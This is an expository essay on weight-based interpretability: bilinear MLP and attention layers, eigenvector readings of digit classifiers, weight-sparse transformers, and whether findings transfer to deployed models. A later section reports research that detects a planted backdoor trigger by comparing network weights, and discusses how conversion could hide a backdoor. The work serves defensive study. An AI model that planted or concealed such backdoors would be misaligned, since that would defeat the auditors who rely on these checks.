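The symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication. The layer isn't linear, since doubling x quadruples m. But the value of neuron n is a sum of products of input coordinates with fixed coefficients:

```
(W_1 x)_n (W_2 x)_n  =  Σ_j Σ_k B_njk x_j x_k        B_njk = (W_1)_nj (W_2)_nk
```

B is a third-order tensor, an array of numbers with three indices instead of a matrix's two. One index selects the neuron, and the other two select input coordinates. Multiplying W_out into B replaces the neuron index with an index for output coordinates, so the layer can be described without referring to neurons.

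*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) explains why bilinear layers help with interpretability. We can write any neuron's output as its input times some factor. For a ReLU neuron the factor is 1 or 0, and in general we have to run the neuron to find out which. For a bilinear neuron the input is (W_2 x)_n and the factor is (W_1 x)_n, a linear function of x that we can read from the weights.

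If the input to a bilinear layer is a sum of 100 active features, the output is a sum over 5,050 pairs of features (counting each feature paired with itself), and each pair's contribution doesn't depend on the other features. In a ReLU layer, a feature's contribution depends on the others, because all the features together determine which neurons are active.

### Adding the layer to path expansion

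Take a model with one layer of 12 attention heads followed by a bilinear MLP layer, and set normalization aside. The vector that enters the MLP layer is a sum of 13 parts: the present token's embedding and the output of each head. The layer multiplies this sum by itself, so each resulting term has two tokens in it. If token a arrives by route p and token b by route q, their contribution to the logit of token c is

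```
α_p α_q  Σ_n (W_U W_out)_cn (W_1 R_p W_E)_na (W_2 R_q W_E)_nb
```

For a route through a head, α is the head's attention to the token and R is the head's W_OV. For the direct route, α is 1 and R is the identity.

If a head reading "The keys are on the" puts 0.4 of its attention on "keys" and 0.4 on "on", this pair of words adds 0.16 (0.4 × 0.4) times a fixed number to the logit of "table", whereas a ReLU layer has no fixed number for a pair of words.

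There are 13 × 13 = 169 pairs of routes, or 91 if we merge those that differ only in order. Each pair has a three-dimensional table, which has 1.25 × 10^14 entries for a vocabulary of 50,000. The table is too large to write out, but any entry can be computed by adding 3,072 products, one per neuron.

Sharkey works out this one-layer case and leaves deeper models as "lengthy exercises for the reader". (His published formula omits W_U in front of the MLP terms. It also has the two attention patterns as a product, A^h A^h′, which looks like a virtual head, but the two heads are in the same layer and each brings in its own token.) He keeps softmax attention, so the attention patterns must still be recorded from a run of the model.

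### The eigenvectors of a product

The simplest bilinear neuron multiplies x1 by x2. Its matrix of coefficients has a single 1, in the row for x1 and the column for x2. Since x1·x2 equals x2·x1, we can split the 1 evenly between the two places without changing the function:

```
[ 0  1 ]         [  0   1/2 ]      eigenvalue  1/2 for the direction (1,  1)
[ 0  0 ]   →     [ 1/2   0  ]      eigenvalue -1/2 for the direction (1, -1)
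```

The second matrix is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and its eigenvectors are at right angles. Writing the function in terms of the eigenvectors gives a difference of two squares:

```
x1 x2  =  1/4 (x1 + x2)²  -  1/4 (x1 - x2)²

inputs        first square    second square    output
x1=1, x2=1         1                0             1
x1=1, x2=0        1/4              1/4            0
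x1=0, x2=0         0                0             0
```

With inputs of 0 or 1, this neuron detects whether both are present. A single input activates both squares equally, and they cancel.

The same steps work for a whole layer. Choose an output direction, such as the row of W_U for one token, and add up the neurons' symmetric matrices in proportion to their effect in that direction. The eigenvectors v_i and eigenvalues λ_i of the resulting matrix give

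```
output in the chosen direction  =  Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²
```

This decomposition is exact, and no term involves two different eigenvectors. If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few squares account for most of the output.

Squaring v_i · x removes its sign, so an eigenvector responds equally to a pattern and to its opposite. Without biases, the whole layer gives the same output for x and −x. Adding a bias to each of the two products inside the layer also gives it linear and constant terms, but training often fails to make good use of them.

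### Reading digit classifiers

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) applied this method to small networks that classify images of handwritten digits. Each network has an embedding, one bilinear layer and an unembedding with one row per digit. The researchers computed the eigenvectors for each digit and displayed them as images, without running the network on any input.

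Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors detect the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different places, and the next two detect the curve at the bottom. Negative eigenvectors detect features that count against a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%.

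Training the same network again from a different starting point gave similar results. The strongest eigenvector for each digit had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between two runs, depending on the network's size. The best-matching pieces in two decompositions of a small language model had a similarity of only about 0.5, but digits are a much easier case, and the higher figure covers only the strongest eigenvectors.

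The images also showed signs of overfitting. In networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors picked out stray pixels near the edge of the picture. Pearce and colleagues used these eigenvectors to construct patterns by hand, covering only pixels used in fewer than 1% of the images. Adding these patterns to an image often made the network misclassify it. This is good evidence that the network uses the eigenvectors, since the researchers predicted the failure from the weights.

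Pearce and colleagues also tried a puzzle from a public interpretability challenge, in which a network labels images "true" or "false" by a hidden rule. The rule is to answer "true" if the image closely resembles a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. Earlier solvers had needed several methods, the original dataset and a hint. Pearce and colleagues found one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector showed the picture.

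This result is less impressive than it appears. The method doesn't work on the challenge's own network, so the researchers trained a bilinear network on the same task and solved that instead. The rule also suits the method unusually well, because a squared match with a single pattern responds to both the pattern and its negative.

### A negation circuit

A digit classifier's output directions are known in advance, but those in the middle of a language model have to be found. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer with bilinear MLP layers on simple children's stories, then found features by training sparse autoencoders on the inputs and outputs of the MLP layers. They could then compute from the weights how strongly each pair of input features drives an output feature.

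One output feature in the fourth layer is active on words such as "not" and "never" and promotes words such as "good" and "safe". Its largest inputs are pairs that combine a negation feature with a feature that promotes words such as "bad". Neither kind of feature has much effect alone. The output feature's two largest eigenvalues by magnitude are 0.62 and −0.66, close to equal and opposite, as in the product x1·x2. A "bad" feature alone activates both eigenvectors, and their contributions roughly cancel. Adding a negation feature makes the contribution from the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue larger than the other.

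An approximation that keeps only these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, or 0.76 counting only cases where the feature is active. So the product describes the main part of the computation but leaves out a good deal. Pearce and colleagues say they cherry-picked this circuit.

They also looked at features more broadly, in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 when the feature was active. This is encouraging, but it depends on how the researchers obtained the features. When they trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long on the same model, with its weights unchanged, the reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, while the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

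The weights therefore determine exactly how features interact, but finding the features requires data. Pearce and colleagues describe a way to find important output directions from the tensor alone, using a form of singular value decomposition, but they demonstrate it only on digits. They also warn that an eigenvector need not represent a single concept, because eigenvectors must be orthogonal and, when many of them matter, the layer's concepts may not be orthogonal.

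### Replacing softmax as well

Softmax is the other obstacle. Bilinear attention replaces it with the product of two scores, each with its own query and key matrices:

```
weight:   a_ij = (x_i^T W_QK1 x_j) (x_i^T W_QK2 x_j)
output:   h_i  = Σ_j≤i a_ij W_OV x_j
```

These attention weights can be negative and don't sum to one. The weight between "the" and "keys" depends only on the stream vectors and positions of those two tokens, so a larger weight on one token no longer means smaller weights on the others.

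A one-layer attention-only model with bilinear attention really is a sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams, so one can interpret its table entries one at a time. But Shlegeris's proof then applies in full, and no such model can predict his four strings, which two softmax heads predict correctly. The model is easier to read because it can compute less, and it would need a second layer or an MLP layer to solve the task.

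Each score in bilinear attention multiplies two stream vectors, and the value adds one more, so the output is a polynomial of degree 5. Stacking layers multiplies the degrees:

```
one bilinear MLP layer                                2
one bilinear attention layer                          5
an attention layer followed by an MLP layer          10
two attention layers                                 25
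twelve attention layers, each with an MLP layer      10^12
```

A general polynomial of degree 25 in 256 variables has more than 10^35 terms, so these models have the same problem that made Redwood Research's attempt to expand ordinary models fail: the number of terms grows too fast. But their expansion, unlike that of ordinary models, is exact and finite, and it can be stored layer by layer in a form whose size grows only in proportion to the number of layers. Some questions about the whole polynomial can be answered from this compact form without writing out the terms.

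### How much performance these models lose

Replacing the MLP layers with bilinear layers barely hurts performance at the sizes tested so far. Noam Shazeer found that in models with about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well as ReLU and GeLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU, the gated layer that many current models use. Pearce and colleagues found that a SwiGLU model with about 30 million parameters reached the same loss as its bilinear counterpart with 6% fewer passes through the data. The bilinear model ran faster, so after equal training time the two models had nearly the same loss (1.337 and 1.336).

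Logan Riggs tested bilinear attention by training four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of SwiGLU or bilinear MLP layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He counted how many batches of data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of MLP layer made almost no difference. The model with bilinear MLP layers and bilinear attention needed roughly 4% more batches than the one with SwiGLU layers and softmax attention.

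Several things make this figure uncertain:

- Bilinear attention has twice as many query and key matrices, which gave those models about 10% more parameters.
- Softmax attention ran much faster in practice because it has highly optimized code. Riggs treated the two as equally fast per step.
- On long texts bilinear attention could be the cheaper of the two, since its cost can grow in proportion to the text's length instead of its square. For heads with 128 dimensions, the advantage would begin at around 16,000 tokens.
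- The models also normalize their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so they don't multiply out completely.

He estimates that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. In his earlier tests on models the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear versions did much worse. He doesn't conclude that they improve with scale, because the earlier tests used training code that other people had tuned for softmax models of that size. He hasn't measured how the gap changes with scale, and two sizes are too few to extrapolate to a large commercial model.

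### Comparing two functions through their weights

One question that the compact form can answer is how similar two networks are. The similarity score that Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use to detect backdoors is a cosine between two functions:

```
                     average of f(x) · g(x)
sim(f, g)  =  ─────────────────────────────────────────
               √( average of |f(x)|²  ×  average of |g(x)|² )
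```

The averages run over inputs x whose coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. For polynomials, one can calculate these averages exactly from the coefficients, without sampling. For example, if f = x1·x2 and g = x1·x2 + x1², the average of f·g is 1, and the averages of f² and g² are 1 and 4, so the similarity is 1/√(1·4) = 0.5.

A normal distribution gives every region of the input space some weight, so the score reaches 1 only when one function is a positive multiple of the other. The score does not depend on the size of that multiple, which can matter. For example, doubling all of a language model's logits raises the probability of its top prediction on every input, but the new model still scores 1 against the original.

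For deep networks, the exact calculation takes too much computation. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues therefore compare the two networks layer by layer, ignoring only the order of the factors within each layer. A score of 1 still means that the networks compute the same function up to scale, but networks that compute the same function can now score below 1. For example, one network might compute x1·x2 and x3·x4 in its first layer, while another computes x1·x3 and x2·x4. If each network multiplies its two results in the second layer, both compute x1·x2·x3·x4, but the layer-by-layer calculation gives them a similarity of 0 because their first layers have no products in common.

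The backdoor experiment used a network with a single bilinear layer, so this problem didn't arise. The trigger worked on 96% of the images that had it, and accuracy on clean test images remained at 81%. To measure how clearly each method separated the network before and after the attack, the researchers took the average similarity between checkpoints from the same period and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from different periods:

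| What they compared | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| The weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, all digits | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs works best, but only for someone who already knows the trigger. The new score is the best of the three methods that don't require knowing it. However, it requires a clean version of the same network for comparison, which an auditor who receives only the finished model won't have. A low score also shows only that the function changed, since teaching the network a new digit in another experiment produced the same kind of drop.

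In a smaller test on language models, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer attention-only model with bilinear attention and 2.9 million parameters, and compared 101 checkpoints with each other. Tensor similarity divided the training into distinct periods with sharp transitions, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. It is hard to tell how meaningful these periods are without an independent account of what the model learned in each. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest comparing individual paths through a model next, which would bring tensor similarity closer to the path expansion of Elhage and colleagues.

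### What the normal distribution assumes

Although the score requires no data, it assumes that inputs follow a normal distribution with independent coordinates, which makes every direction equally likely. But a language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens receives only 4,096 different embeddings, some far more common than others. The score therefore counts differences on inputs that no text could produce, and may give little weight to a difference that matters for one rare token.

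High degrees make the mismatch worse. Under a standard normal distribution, the average square of a term containing x^25 comes mostly from values of x about seven standard deviations from the mean.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested how much the assumption matters by training one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, with numbers drawn from nine different distributions. For eight of the nine, tensor similarity correlated above 0.9 with how similar the networks' outputs were on the real inputs. In the ninth, the last number was always −10, so it was practically never the answer. Many weights had no effect on the result, and the correlation fell to 0.61.

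The eight good results are weaker evidence than they seem. Six of the distributions were symmetric around zero, and a bilinear layer without biases gives the same output for a list and its negative. Networks trained on those six were about 50% accurate or less, so most of the comparisons were between networks that hadn't learned the task. The ninth case is probably closer to language, where the inputs that occur are a tiny part of the space of possible inputs.

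The assumption suits a search for backdoors, which should cover inputs that ordinary data leaves out. It is less suited to explaining what a model does with English, where one would rather ignore differences that appear only on nonsense inputs.

### Fewer connections instead of simpler algebra

A bilinear model can be multiplied out, but its tensors are as dense as any other model's weights. Weight-sparse transformers keep softmax and the usual activation functions, so their layers can't be multiplied out, but each neuron has so few connections that a person can follow them.

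In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of every weight matrix to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then wrote 20 simple prediction tasks and searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each one with the rest of the model fixed at its average activations. At the same loss, these circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models.

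The circuit for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The circuit uses less than a quarter of the 41 connections between its four main components and the rest of the model.

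Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Correctly predicting a surprising failure is better evidence of understanding than the circuit's small size. Still, the circuits were hand-picked and each took about a day of work, and Gao and colleagues say that full confidence would require some form of causal scrubbing.

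Many individual weights in weight-sparse transformers are also interpretable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* applied the same interpretability test to Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, and found that far fewer weights passed.

Weight sparsity reduces a model's efficiency much more than bilinear layers do. Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and don't expect them ever to be as efficient as ordinary models.

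*Legible-by-Construction* makes a smaller change, passing each entry of a head's value vector through a sigmoid. This keeps the entry between 0 and 1, so it can represent how far some property holds at that token. Extra penalties during training push the entries towards 0 or 1 and make them active in few contexts. In models with 125 million parameters, 44% to 62% of the entries became selective detectors of this kind. The companion design for MLP layers builds each unit as an explicit logical operation, such as "A and B" or "A but not B".

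An earlier version forced each head's output to correspond to vocabulary tokens, which would have made the output readable by definition. But the heads then produced the same output in every context, a push towards common words. The later design therefore restricts what a head detects but not its output.

The sigmoid prevents some of the model from being multiplied out. In the first layer, each token still has a fixed value vector, so the OV table can still be computed. In later layers, the residual stream is a sum of contributions, and the sigmoid of a sum can't be split into a separate term for each one. Knowing that a unit computes "A and B" also doesn't explain what A and B stand for, and each can still mix several concepts. The paper reports that language-modelling performance matched a conventional model's, but this is based on only one training run per design.

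### Whether the results carry over to deployed models

Companies deploy ordinary transformers, and an explanation of an altered model may not apply to the models they use. Researchers can answer this objection in three ways, by using the altered model instead, converting an ordinary model, or showing that both kinds of model work in the same way.

Using the altered model avoids the problem of transfer, which is why any drop in performance matters so much. Bilinear models are the most plausible candidates. Riggs thinks companies wouldn't adopt them for their most capable systems if they were, say, 50% less efficient, but suggests that smaller bilinear models could still be useful for narrow tasks that demand high reliability. However, no one has yet shown both good performance and a thorough explanation in the same model. Riggs measured only the loss of his 500-million-parameter models, and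 the language model in the tensor similarity experiment was more than 100 times smaller.

Conversion is possible because the function in a SwiGLU layer, z times the sigmoid of βz, becomes linear when β reaches 0. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β while training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on another 400 million tokens. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained for equally long with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. They didn't interpret the converted model, which still had softmax attention. As with GPT-2 without normalization, an explanation of the converted model would be only approximately true of the original.

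Gao and colleagues tried a looser form of conversion. They trained a weight-sparse model together with maps, called bridges, that translate between its activations and those of an ordinary four-layer model. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit for predicting a colon had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary and cover only two tasks. The sparse model is also a trained substitute, so, like a transcoder, it could match the original's activations while computing them differently.

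The evidence that both kinds of model work alike is suggestive but limited. The long lists that caused errors in the weight-sparse model also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, although Gao and colleagues hadn't built those models to have that weakness. Both kinds of model also tend to find the same tokens hard to predict. If mechanisms like the averaging of brackets recur across architectures, researchers could use the readable models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 for this purpose.

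That would help someone find a mechanism in a deployed model, because they could then test for it directly, but it wouldn't help much in ruling one out. A backdoor comes from a particular model's training, so its absence from a readable model isn't evidence that a separately trained model lacks it. If the readable model was converted from another model, someone would have to show that the conversion hadn't removed or hidden the backdoor. Tensor similarity can't show this, because it only works when both networks are polynomials.
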